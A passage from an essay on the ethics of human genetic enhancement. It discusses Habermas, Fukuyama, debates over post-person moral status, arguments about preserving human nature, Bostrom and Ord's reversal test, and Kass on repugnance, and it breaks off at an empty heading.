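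Such reactions reflect how people see human life, but they are poor evidence of what to forbid. Habermas himself quotes a survey of earlier debates about whether medicine had reached a limit it must not pass, from vaccination to heart surgery and organ transplants. None of these debates stopped the technology, and few people now wish they had.

### Why be moral at all?

Habermas thinks the question of why we should be moral needs an ethical answer, one about the kind of life we want. Telling someone that it would be wrong not to be moral doesn't explain why that should matter to her. He thinks the human world would be unbearable without guilt and forgiveness, or the happiness people find in solidarity, and that life in a "moral void" would not be worth living. He takes some encouragement from the fact that when religion lost its hold on public life, most people did not become cynics but rebuilt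 their common life around human rights. He fears, though, that biotechnology may weaken the wish to tell right from wrong by gradually changing what people take themselves to be.

Habermas is probably right that moral arguments can't supply the wish to be moral, but the connection he draws between that wish and genetics is much weaker. He describes morality as a "porous shell" that protects vulnerable bodies and the persons who live in them. Mendieta (2002), in *El debate sobre el futuro de la especie humana*, explains that human beings are born unfinished and at the mercy of others, and become independent only because others bring them up. Editing an embryo for musical ability changes none of this. The girl with the good ear can still break a leg or be humiliated at school, and she needs friends as much as anyone. If morality exists to protect such vulnerable creatures, she has as much reason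 to want it as her unedited cousin.

Fenton objects to privileging the species' present self-understanding, since any self-understanding depends on what the species is like at the time. This is a fair answer to Habermas's remark that there seems to be no alternative to the present one. But a society might come to believe that it had made some people to serve others, and that belief would be worse than a belief in equality even though it fit the society's circumstances. Habermas can therefore defend the present self-understanding as better than some possible successors. However, he would be defending it on moral grounds, because it supports equality, when he set out to show that equality depends on it.

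### What may a liberal state forbid?

A liberal state is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Habermas accepts this even where it works against his own side. He says the state may not adopt one side's view of the moral status of early embryos, because reasonable people disagree about it. Yet he defends legal limits on liberal eugenics. He considers a right to "a genetic inheritance immune from artificial intervention", which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had requested, with room for medical exceptions. If species ethics is a kind of ethics, it is unclear how a neutral state could enforce it.

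Part of his justification doesn't need species ethics. Parents, like anyone else, may not use their freedom to damage other people's freedom. Habermas therefore thinks enhancement is compatible with liberalism only if it leaves the child free to lead her own life and to deal with others as an equal. He thinks his American colleagues are too relaxed about this because they follow a tradition, going back to John Locke, of seeing the state as the main threat to liberty. He prefers the view that the state must also protect weaker people from the power of other private persons, and parents have a great deal of power over an embryo.

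Habermas argues that citizens couldn't remove the problem by voting for enhancement, because their consensus would be "either too strong or too weak". If the law committed everyone to particular improvements, it would impose collective goals on private lives. If it only permitted them, parents would still be responsible for what they chose.

He is right about compulsory improvements, but permitting an edit was never meant to relieve parents of responsibility for it. The law lets parents give a child a strict religious upbringing, and she can still hold it against them as an adult. Permitting an edit likewise leaves open whether the parents acted well, and that open question is no reason to prohibit the edit. Protecting children's freedom and equality would be a neutral reason for prohibition, but the state would need grounds for expecting the edit to damage that freedom or equality. It would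 have such grounds for an edit that made children docile, but a ban on improving memory would rely on predictions about alienation that nobody has been able to test.

Habermas can also argue that a neutral state already relies on species ethics, so it isn't just one idea of the good life among many. Such a state stays out of citizens' ethical disagreements because it regards them as equals who direct their own lives, so it can protect that understanding without taking sides. This argument would work if the shared understanding ruled out genetic design. But Harris and Savulescu also regard people as equals who direct their own lives, and they deny that this requires genes nobody chose. The part of species ethics that everyone can accept therefore doesn't forbid the musical edit. The claim about unchosen genes would forbid it, but many reasonable citizens reject that claim.

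Mendieta suspects that species ethics may be a disguise for something like Aristotle's metaphysics of essences, which Habermas is supposed to have given up. Drawing on John Rawls and Peter Singer, he argues that someone could accept genetic engineering and still hold Habermas's political principles. Fenton asks what happens if people vote for genetic engineering. Her main targets are Fukuyama and the American bioethicist George Annas, who call it intrinsically wrong but also want humanity to decide about it democratically. She thinks Habermas shares their misplaced confidence in the voters. Such a vote would be a particular problem for him because he holds that people can find the right understanding of themselves only in "a common endeavor". If they debated the matter properly and decided that they were happy to design their children, he could disagree, but he could hardly say that the species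 had misunderstood itself.

Critics also disagree about whether Habermas has given up too much of his neutrality or too little. Kavoulakos (2004), in *Ruptured formalism*, thinks that bioethics forces him to overturn his strict distinction between moral and ethical questions and to abandon his refusal to deal with ethical ones. Moss (2006), in *Contra Habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, argues nearly the opposite, that Habermas still practises an "ethics of abstention" taken from Kant and so retreats from Critical Theory, the German tradition of social thought in which he made his name. Its members drew on several sciences and, as Moss describes them, held that scholars must defend their values openly and not hide behind neutrality. Moss thinks that any ethics of biotechnology presupposes some understanding of human biology, and that Habermas's rejection of liberal eugenics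 is worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

Each has a point. Habermas takes a position on how human beings should see themselves, but he says little about their biology except that they are frail and slow to mature. A fuller account might help him predict what editing would do to people, but it would also give citizens more to disagree about and make it harder for him to claim that the state could act on his view while staying neutral.

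### What is left to protect

Some readers are more sympathetic to Habermas. Häyry (2012), in *Protecting Humanity*, presents what he takes to be the core of Habermas's views on the morality, ethics and regulation of these technologies. In a book two years earlier, he had argued that several conflicting outlooks on genetics can each be coherent, and that nobody is entitled to call one of them the only rational choice. That seems a fair way to treat species ethics. A thoughtful person can hold to species ethics, which is more than many liberals allow, but a legislator needs something stronger to bind people who disagree. *Habermas and the Question of Bioethics* (2019) is more favourable still, crediting Habermas with a radical critique of the liberal idea of autonomy that uses no metaphysical premises, and suggesting that his approach could guide debate about germline editing and the rights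 of future generations.

Hockings (*Ethical Perspectives*, 2024) thinks that a case based only on autonomy is too narrow. He would draw on Habermas's wider theories of modernity and social change, and he recommends that society take a precautionary approach. Precaution may be easier to reconcile with neutrality than a permanent right to an unedited genome. A government can delay a new drug without deciding what makes a life good, and it can approve the drug when the evidence improves. But a government that delays a drug knows which side effects to look for, such as liver problems. With genetic editing, it would have to look for changes in how parents regard their children and how designed people regard themselves, which are harder to detect.

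Habermas cares about human DNA only because of those changes. He says the problem is how, and how widely, people use genetic engineering, not the technology itself. He has doubts even about embryo selection, which leaves DNA unchanged, because parents create a life on condition that it passes their test. He would have little to complain about if doctors edited every embryo for health and people went on treating one another as equals. But the loss he fears would have happened if parents came to think of their children as purchases, even if nobody edited an embryo.

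## Do equal rights depend on a shared human nature?

Fukuyama thinks people have equal rights because they share a nature, so if some parents gave their children a different nature, the reason for treating everyone as equals would no longer hold. Habermas also fears that biotechnology could undermine equality, but he worries about how it would change the way people see themselves.

### Where rights come from

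In *Natural Rights and Human History*, Fukuyama starts from a complaint by James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who wanted to drop talk of rights and simply try to meet human needs. Fukuyama replies with the case of a powerful community leader who has ruined his liver by drinking and a penniless, dying patient on life support in a public hospital whose liver is healthy. If only needs counted, doctors should take the patient's liver, since many people depend on the leader. No liberal society allows this, because the patient has a right to life that other people's needs don't override.

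Fukuyama considers three possible sources of such rights: God, nature, and human law and custom. He settles on human nature, which all peoples have in common, because he finds problems with the other two. Many people believe that rights come from God, but citizens of different faiths will never agree about religion, and he follows John Locke in thinking that a state needs a basis they can share. Law and custom vary from country to country. If rights are whatever a society declares them to be, a campaigner has no answer to the Chinese government when it ranks collective rights above those of jailed dissidents, or to a society that follows all the right procedures and permits slavery.

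Fukuyama's argument is too quick. He rejects religion as a basis for rights because there is no consensus on it, yet he concedes in the same essay that there will never be consensus on a set of natural rights. He also leaves out the possibility that moral argument can show slavery to be wrong without appealing to God, custom or what is typical of the species. A follower of Kant would say that slavery treats a rational being as a tool, and a utilitarian would say that it makes people miserable. Both would object even in a country that had voted for slavery. Both arguments rely on facts about the slave, such as her ability to reason and suffer, but those facts would matter just as much if she belonged to another species.

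Fukuyama also has to explain how facts about human beings can justify claims about how to treat them. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in holding that wants, needs and happiness connect the facts to the claims. Some natural desires are ugly, however, and the anthropologist Robin Fox argued that evolutionary biology would support a natural right to revenge. Fukuyama accepts that nobody can derive rights directly from human nature, and relies on philosophical argument to determine which human ends matter most. But choosing among natural desires requires some standard other than their being natural.

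### Factor X

Fukuyama defines human nature statistically, as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than environment. He uses "typical" as students of animal behaviour do when they say that forming pairs is typical of robins but not of gorillas, which is true even if an occasional robin stays solitary.

To explain why human beings deserve equal respect, Fukuyama sets aside accidental traits such as race, sex, wealth and talent, and calls what remains Factor X. People have proposed many candidates, including reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness, but he thinks none is enough alone. *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama* reproduces a passage from his book that describes Factor X as "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole". He gives special weight to the emotions, which he thinks matter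 at least as much as reason because they give people their purposes.

The parts of this whole depend on each other, so Fukuyama expects that changing one will damage others. In a 2004 magazine article on transhumanism, he argued that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. In *Our Posthuman Future*, he uses Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* to show how much people could lose without complaining. Huxley's characters are healthy and contented, but they have no families and face no difficult choices. Their rulers have bred them into castes that differ as much as people and animals do.

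Fukuyama cites a letter that Thomas Jefferson wrote near the end of his life, in which Jefferson said that the mass of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama argues that political equality rests on this natural fact, and that biotechnology could make it false. He also takes from Nietzsche the warning that if there is no clear line between human beings and other creatures, only a series of gradations, there will be gradations among human beings too, and the strong will see no reason to hold back.

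### A treaty to protect the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the American health lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) turned much the same idea into a draft treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would oblige states to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm carrying an intentional heritable change. Starting either kind of pregnancy would become an international crime, and no country could sign with reservations. The lawyers wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that scientists would have to get the law changed before going ahead. They allowed that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but they saw no such catastrophe coming.

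According to the draft's preamble, human rights "derive from our common humanity", and the creation of a new species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". Annas and colleagues feared that posthumans might see ordinary people as savages fit for slavery, and that ordinary people might try to kill the posthumans first.

The ban covers much more than the changes that raise this fear. It has no exception for therapy, so it would stop doctors from correcting the Tay-Sachs mutation in an embryo, even though the correction would not create a new species. The preamble also expresses the worry that genetically altered people would be "deprived of their human rights". Nobody can be deprived of rights they don't have, so the drafters were assuming that people keep their human rights even if their genes put them outside the present species. That assumption is hard to reconcile with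 the idea that human rights come from belonging to the species.

No state has adopted the convention, but existing law contains a milder version of the idea. *Germline engineering and human rights* points out that the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biology and medicine, is unusual among binding human rights treaties in being concerned with the species as well as with individuals and society. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), 29 countries have ratified the treaty, and more than 50 have laws or regulations that require restraint over heritable changes. The statement's signatories say that policymakers introduced these prohibitions to protect human rights and the fundamental equality of all people.

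### Does everyone have Factor X?

People already differ in every component of Factor X. Some reason better than others, some feel little for anyone else, and a man with advanced dementia may have lost most of his language. If respect depended on how much of each quality a person had, people would already be unequal, and if it depended on having all of them, some people would deserve no respect.

Fukuyama tries to avoid this by saying that every member of the species has a genetic endowment that allows him or her to become a whole human being. But some children are born with genetic conditions so severe that they will never speak or make a moral choice. Fukuyama could reply that these children belong to a species whose members typically can, but that only describes what is common. Most human beings have ten fingers, and nobody thinks that a child born with nine has a weaker claim to respect.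 He would still need to show why people who lack a common trait should have the rights of those who have it.

The norm also fails to exclude people who have more of some trait than usual. Suppose an edit gives a girl an exceptional memory. She still reasons, talks, loves her friends and loses her temper, so she has every component of Factor X. An edit that left her unable to feel grief or guilt would be different, and Fukuyama's idea of a whole explains well why it would be a terrible thing to do to a child. But although it would damage her life, she would still have a right not to be enslaved.

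Larry Arnhart, a political scientist who favours basing morality on human nature, also found Factor X confusing. Reviewing the book in the Claremont Review of Books, he noted that Fukuyama declines to adopt Arnhart's list of twenty natural desires because such lists are controversial, but then relies on every one of them. *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future'* raises a harder question about whether Fukuyama would have denied natural rights to Neanderthals, who presumably lacked the exact human combination. If a Neanderthal could talk to us and begged us not to kill her, it would be monstrous to dismiss her plea because her genome differed slightly from ours.

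Nick Bostrom argues in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that posthumans could have dignity in two senses. One is full moral status, which brings a right to basic respect, and the other is a kind of excellence, such as composure or nobility of character. He argues that dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on its ancestry. Western societies once denied full moral status to women, people of other races and men without property, but later extended it to them. Bostrom sees no reason why they couldn't extend it to posthumans too, and he doesn't think anyone who already has it would lose it.

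John Harris would also replace the term "human rights." In "Taking the 'Human' Out of Human Rights" (2011), he argued that such rights are both too universal and not universal enough, because they go to every member of one species, whatever that member's capacities, and to nobody outside it. He would instead give the rights to persons, a category he thinks will matter more as our descendants cease to be human in the present sense. This would allow the Neanderthal to have rights, but the man with dementia, whom Fukuyama wanted to protect, may no longer count as a person on a strict test of capacities.

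### Thresholds and degrees

If rights are based on capacities, beings with greater capacities might have stronger rights, depending on how capacity relates to moral status. On a threshold view, all beings with enough of the relevant capacity have equal status. On a graded view, status keeps rising with the capacity.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of an antidote and three poisoned patients of the same age, with equally good lives ahead of them. Ann reasons about as well as most people. Ben is the cleverest person ever born without enhancement. Cara is enhanced, and her reasoning exceeds Ben's by as much as his exceeds a cat's. On the threshold view, all three are persons, so the doctors should draw lots. On the graded view, they should treat Cara first, but they should also treat Ben before Ann, which hardly anyone believes. The graded view therefore threatens equality among people alive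 today, even if no one like Cara ever exists.

Allen Buchanan defends the threshold view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks that persons are beings who can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer for their own actions. Anyone who can do these things deserves to be reasoned with rather than manipulated, and Buchanan can't see how having more of this ability could matter as much as having it at all. If Ann takes longer than Cara to follow an argument, Cara should still reason with her. On his view, enhancement would therefore make persons more capable without giving them a higher moral status.

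Ann and Ben could also be equals without Cara being equal to them. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement affects status, from a weak one, above which only a very large improvement does. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal and still belong in the same class, while a much better student belongs in the advanced one. If personhood is like the intermediate class, Cara is a post-person. Ann and Ben then draw lots when only they are ill, but Cara is treated first when she is ill too.

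Buchanan's other reason for doubt is that persons are already inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher moral status. Agar reports Jeff McMahan's reply that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people think it permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if that is the only way to save a town. Sacrificing a post-person might be justified only if it saved two towns.

Philosophers who base moral status on respect for rational capacities disagree about this. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012) defends Buchanan's equality assumption against David DeGrazia, who had argued that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* claims the opposite, that anyone who takes the respect-based view must accept a higher threshold for the radically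 enhanced.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, concludes that Buchanan's response fails, both in doubting that post-persons could exist and in doubting that their existence would harm ordinary people. He suggests that defenders of enhancement could reply instead that post-persons might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm, but wouldn't necessarily make the overall distribution of immunity worse. Persons already have far more protection than mice. If half of humanity became post-persons, some beings would gain protection and others would lose it, but the new distribution wouldn't obviously be less fair.

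That answers someone who objects that the world as a whole is unfair. It is a much weaker answer to Ann, who had an equal chance of getting the antidote before Cara existed and now has none.

Ronald Sandler tries to reassure Ann in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*. He argues that if moral status depends on a being's own capacities and relationships, the unenhanced keep the status they always had. A commenter replied with the example of a flock in which most of the chickens have been enhanced to the level of chimpanzees. The ordinary chickens haven't changed, but when food runs short they will be the last to eat. Sandler accepts this and compares it to population growth, which also leaves everyone with a smaller share and isn't wrong in itself. He says it would be wrong, however, to deliberately bring about a situation in which some have to be sacrificed for others,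 which is the kind of situation Ann was worried about.

### Agar's argument from supreme opportunities

Agar believes that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. He assumes that they would behave perfectly and treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserve, but he fears that ordinary persons would deserve less than they do now. Fukuyama instead fears that posthumans would enslave people.

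The nuclear plant is a supreme emergency, in which people may sacrifice a few to prevent a disaster. Agar adds supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. Nobody may kill one person in an experiment to find a cure for others, but scientists kill rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and many people think they are right to. Humans' protection from such experiments would survive the arrival of post-persons if it rests on their ability to reason, but not if it rests on nobody ranking above them. Agar thinks the second explanation fits the way people treat animals, and he points out that ordinary persons would be ideal subjects for research into the diseases of post-persons. Since nobody has a duty to create such needy beings, he concludes that people shouldn't take the risk.

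All this depends on there being a higher status, and Agar admits that he can't describe what would qualify a being for it. He says this is to be expected, because if the qualification is a form of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could already do it. So he argues for the higher status by induction. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and practical reason can go on improving without limit, so a fourth level probably exists above persons. He adds that we should defer to enhanced beings who sincerely report having found it, just as he accepts from mathematicians that 0.999 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

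Three cases, including a rock, are very few for an induction. The step from sheep to persons also has an explanation, which is that we can reason with persons but not with sheep. That explanation doesn't carry over to the next step, because Cara can reason with Ann.

David Wasserman, in a reply to Agar, doubted that humans would have good reason to defer to the enhanced on this question, or that the enhanced would be likely to conclude that they ranked higher. He objected that Agar writes as if experts could settle moral questions as they settle mathematical ones. Michael Smith, the philosopher Agar relies on, had pointed only to the slow agreement people have reached on slavery, women's rights and democracy. All three of those changes were towards equality, which is a problem for Agar. If better reasoning continued the trend, post-persons would be less inclined than we are to rank people.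 They would also have a stake in the answer, whereas a mathematician gains nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1. Wasserman also questioned whether demanding needs would make it wrong to create beings of higher status, if such beings are possible. Agar responded to his commentators in "Still Afraid of Needy Post-Persons".

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, grants Agar that post-persons could exist but finds two gaps in the rest of his argument. First, monkeys may well be worse off because people exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would mistreat nobody. The proper comparison is with a world in which people always treated animals as morality requires, compensating them when compensation was due, and it isn't clear that monkeys would be worse off there. Second, even if ordinary people did lose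 overall, the good lives of the post-persons might outweigh the loss. Douglas imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world of animals at some cost to the animals, and it doesn't seem clearly wrong for the observer to do so.

The first of these points damages Agar's argument, because his evidence about monkeys comes from a world full of cruelty. The second is less persuasive than it looks, because the observer belongs to neither group and risks nothing, whereas the people deciding whether to create post-persons might themselves end up in the laboratory.

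Ordinary people might also suffer a milder loss, exclusion from politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* gives the example of children, whom adults don't allow to vote in a political system that children couldn't run. Superenhanced beings might likewise be entitled to run a political system too complicated for ordinary people to take part in. Equal moral status wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since children matter as much as adults and still can't vote. But most adults only partly understand the political systems they live under, and the usual remedy is to explain things better rather than take away their vote.

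### Would rights lapse, or would people violate them?

Fukuyama's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people would lose their equal rights if they no longer shared a nature, because nothing would justify those rights. The second is that the powerful would violate those rights. People still have rights when others violate them, just as a householder still has a right to her property after a burglary. Expecting violations is therefore a reason to protect equal rights, but it doesn't show that people would lack them.

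Fukuyama's case for the first claim is weak. Jefferson himself wrote, in a letter about the abilities of black people, that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over others. If Newton's genius gave him no right to rule, it is hard to see how someone edited to be a genius could have one. Even people bred with saddles on their backs would have rights, including those who were bad at claiming them. Agar's version of the first claim is more serious, but it requires a moral status above that of persons, which nobody has managed to describe.

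The second claim is a prediction, and it doesn't need Factor X. *Naturaleza humana y derechos posthumanos* (Gaitán, 2021), a recent defence of Fukuyama, reduces the objections to his critique to two arguments and holds that neither refutes it. Gaitán is particularly concerned with how humans and posthumans would live together. This seems the most promising ground for a defence, because a sound philosophical basis for human rights would not by itself protect people from posthuman violence.

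History only partly supports the prediction. Slave owners belonged to the same species as their slaves, as did the perpetrators and victims of every genocide. A shared nature did not prevent these abuses. Bostrom adds that editing would probably produce a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who have none, rather than two separate camps. He also points out that modern societies already rely on laws and institutions to stop some groups from enslaving or killing others. Those laws protect people despite differences in strength and intelligence.

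Enhancement could still remove one defence that the victims of racism have had. Racists claimed that other races were less intelligent or less capable of governing themselves, and their opponents could show these claims were false. If some people really were far more capable because of their genes, opponents of a new hierarchy couldn't dispute the difference. They would have to persuade the gifted, who might not want to listen, that greater ability gives nobody a right to rule.

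Fukuyama would have the state permit genetic technology for therapy and restrict it for enhancement, and Annas and colleagues would prohibit heritable changes altogether by treaty. Yet in one of the futures that *Our Posthuman Future* describes, the wealthy routinely screen their embryos, until looks and intelligence reveal a young person's social class. Screening does not require editing DNA or creating a new species, so the treaty would not stop it. A government that wanted to prevent this outcome would have to limit what parents may select for, or pay for poorer parents to screen theirs.

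## Is there a human nature to preserve, and is it good?

Fukuyama appealed to human nature to explain equal rights. Someone who thinks rights don't depend on human nature might still want to preserve it, either because it is good in itself or because it determines what is good for people. Whether humans have a nature is largely a question for biologists, and answering it doesn't settle the moral question of whether they should keep it. Smallpox, for example, existed, but hardly anyone regrets its eradication.

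### Species without essences

In the traditional sense, an essence is a property that all members of a kind have, that nothing else has, and that explains what they are like. Gold has an essence because every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and that number explains how the metal behaves. Evolution makes it very unlikely that a species has one. Children differ from their parents and mutations keep appearing, so a trait that everyone has today may be missing from some people in later generations. The obvious candidates for a human essence already have exceptions, since some people never learn to speak and some have an extra chromosome.

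David Hull, an American philosopher of biology, concluded that a species is more like a family than like a chemical element. People belong to the human species by descent, just as a child who takes after none of her relatives still belongs to her family. Hull thought that if some trait turned out to be universal among humans and unique to them, this would be a temporary accident, and he didn't want to base human rights on anything so precarious.

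Even philosophers who want to protect a human essence concede much of this. In *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, Goldin (2026) calls himself "a kind of bioconservative" but accepts that the genetic differences between species are gradual and that biologists have no agreed way to draw the lines. He adds that the change from present people to the cyborgs of a later century might be just as gradual, and that the cyborgs might well call themselves human.

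Human genes have also always changed, and Buchanan (2012) cites this in *Better Than Human* to argue that intervention is no offence against nature. Most adult mammals can't digest the sugar in milk, and few human adults could until mutations spread among herding peoples within roughly the last ten thousand years. Few people think those mutations damaged human nature. Keeping the human genome fixed would therefore be new, though this doesn't show that editing it is wise, because natural change can be harmful too.

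We can still describe what people are generally like. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposes defining human nature as the traits that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. This includes walking on two legs but not the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds but learns for themselves. A trait can belong to human nature in this sense even if some people lack it and chimpanzees share it. The definition isn't a test of who is human, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to have these traits.

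The philosopher Tim Lewens also accepts only a loose, descriptive notion of human nature, and he fears that people will mistake it for an essence. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?*, quote his advice to leave human nature out of debates about enhancement. They disagree, and their reasons concern what is good for living things more than genetics.

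### Buchanan's case against preservation

Buchanan defines human nature, much as Machery does, as the traits that most mature human beings have, that education can't easily remove, and that help explain widespread behaviour and the differences between humans and other animals. Some traits that meet this definition will be unpleasant.

Buchanan (2008), in *Human nature and enhancement*, addresses two worries. One is that altering or destroying human nature is bad in itself. His answer goes roughly like this:

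1. Human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones.
2. It would be good to remove a bad characteristic, unless doing so endangered too much that is good.
3. There is no reason to believe that removing some of the bad would endanger the good so seriously as to make the removal impermissible.
4. So there is nothing wrong in itself with altering or destroying human nature.

His example is a bias against people we regard as outsiders, which some evolutionary biologists think natural selection has made widespread. If a treatment could weaken it, there might be fewer wars. We want fewer wars because war causes suffering, and that reason would be just as good if the bias came from poor schooling instead of natural selection.

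The argument is more convincing about altering human nature than about destroying it. Human nature presumably includes affection and curiosity as well as bigotry, so destroying all of it would destroy affection and curiosity too. Buchanan can agree that this would be terrible, but he would say the reason is that people had lost those traits, and that the loss would be no less terrible if the traits had been rare.

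The other worry is that changing human nature would leave people unable to tell what is good, because human nature provides the standard. Buchanan replies that people already judge human nature. Someone who calls cruelty a bad part of it is using an idea of the good that she didn't get from what is typical of humans. Groll and Lott quote his comparison of human nature to a canvas. A canvas limits what an artist can paint on it, but an artist with other canvases can ask whether one of them would suit her better.

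But people have to judge changes to human nature with the minds they have, and a change that took away a man's sympathy might also take away his ability to see what he had lost. Agar, who opposed creating post-persons, offers a test for this kind of danger. As Goldin reports it, an enhancement is radical if it makes people reject how they used to value their activities and experiences, as happens to the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Goldin objects that religious conversion and growing up can do the same. A child who hates practising scales may acquire musical tastes that she would not have welcomed in advance. Distinguishing growing up from being body-snatched means saying which changes of values are for the worse, and that requires an idea of the good. Buchanan claims only that changing human nature *need not* deprive people of their judgment. Some changes might, which is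 a reason to be more careful with edits that affect sympathy or reasoning than with edits that enlarge the lungs.

### Are the good and bad traits too entangled?

The usual reply to Buchanan is that human traits depend on each other too closely for anyone to remove the bad ones safely. Fukuyama made this point about jealousy and love. It also applies to biology, because many genes affect more than one trait. Two copies of the sickle-cell variant cause a serious disease, but one copy gives some protection against malaria, so removing the variant from everyone in a malarial region would remove that protection along with the disease.

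Such cases are good reason to be careful, but they don't show that nothing can change safely. If every trait depended tightly on every other, evolution could hardly have given adults the ability to digest milk without ruining their other traits. Buchanan argues in *Beyond Humanity?* that a proper understanding of evolutionary biology should inform the debate. Here, that suggests finding out which traits depend on which. We may find that perfect pitch can be changed safely but that changing aggression would damage other traits.

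The reply is also a caution about risk, not a claim about essence. Suppose geneticists established beyond reasonable doubt that an edit reduced hostility to outsiders and did nothing else. Someone who had objected only because traits are entangled would have no objection left, whereas someone who thought human nature inviolable would still object. Entanglement is a reason for caution about new drugs too, but nobody thinks a drug with unknown side effects violates the human essence. Germline edits call for more caution than most drugs because descendants inherit them.

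### The reversal test

People who weigh the risks of a change may also overrate what they already have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price, and told each customer which one was the status quo. About 60 per cent of those with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, unreliable supply chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6 per cent of each group chose the service the other group had. Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from the same irrational preference for the way things are, which they call status quo bias.

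Their test for status quo bias is to consider the opposite change. Suppose a critic thinks that a safe treatment to make everyone a little cleverer would do more harm than good, because people would get bored more quickly and invent worse weapons. She should then consider a treatment to make everyone a little less clever. If she thinks that this would be bad too, she must think that the present average is better than anything slightly above or below it. That is possible but unlikely, just as a point picked at random in hilly country is unlikely to be the top of a hill. She therefore needs to explain why human intelligence happens to be at its best level now. If she can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for her original judgment.

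Reversing the change also shows a weakness in the claim that intelligence benefits people only by giving them an advantage over others. Bostrom and Ord quote a critic who says that if all parents selected for intelligence, their children would be no better off. By the same reasoning, a poison that slowed every child's thinking equally would do no harm.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level:

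- **Evolution.** The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed hearts that were much too big or too small. But a bigger brain once demanded scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and plentiful food and caesareans have reduced both costs. Natural selection also favours whatever spreads genes, which may not be what makes people happy.
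- **The cost of change.** The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. Schools would similarly have to rewrite their lessons for cleverer pupils. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools rewrite lessons anyway, and that the cost would come once while the benefit would last.
- **Risk.** Nobody can foresee all the effects of greater intelligence. But a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry, so unknown effects may be good as well as bad.
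- **Whose good counts.** On some moral views, nobody has a duty to bring better-off people into existence. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive now would also gain from a more capable younger generation, which might cure their diseases.

A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the trouble of adjusting to change. In its thought experiment, a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later, the chemical begins to disappear. People will now become cleverer than they were before the accident unless someone puts the chemical back. Almost nobody would do that, even though it would spare schools from having to adjust. Anyone who would leave the water clean seems to think that greater intelligence is worth the trouble of getting used to it.

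Bostrom and Ord have a strong case for small improvements in intelligence or memory, but they concede that their reversal test is less decisive about very large changes. A critic can oppose tripling human intelligence without thinking the present level is best, because she may think the best level is somewhere in between. The test also works only for traits that come in degrees, and some proposals, such as merging several people's minds into one, have no obvious opposite. And it concerns only consequences, so even if the amateur musicians showed that a better ear would be good for their daughter, Habermas would still object that they had chosen it for her.

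People can also want to keep something without thinking it is the best option. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent then refused to swap for the other item. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to what they had, which needn't be irrational. Someone who values human nature because it is ours may be attached to it in the same way, but if so, she isn't claiming that it is especially good.

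### Repugnance

Kass thinks that people can sometimes recognise a violation of human nature before they can explain it. In an article on cloning, he called widespread horror and revulsion "prima facie evidence of foulness and violation" and put the burden of proof on those who would dismiss such feelings as timidity or superstition. Goldin traces the idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who recommended imagining what humanity might become and using our revulsion to learn what we value. Goldin says that a man with an artificial heart doesn't arouse this feeling, but the thought of a brain connected by wi-fi to other brains does.

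Kass is right that people often notice that something is wrong before they can say why, but they also feel revulsion at things that aren't wrong. Goldin's example is the disgust that interracial marriage used to arouse. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum traces disgust to its evolutionary origin, and speculates that a reaction that kept people away from putrid and dangerous things may also make them recoil from those who look different. Goldin thinks that Jonas escapes part of this criticism, because nobody can be prejudiced against beings who don't exist yet. This seems too generous. Someone who is uncomfortable around disabled people may well recoil for the same bad reason from a picture of descendants with metal limbs.

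*Beyond Therapy*, the report of the council that Kass chaired, relied less on feelings. One of its main concerns was that drugs and implants act on people who remain passive, whereas training and study work through a person's own efforts. People can discuss this reason without first sharing a feeling.

### What does natural law forbid?

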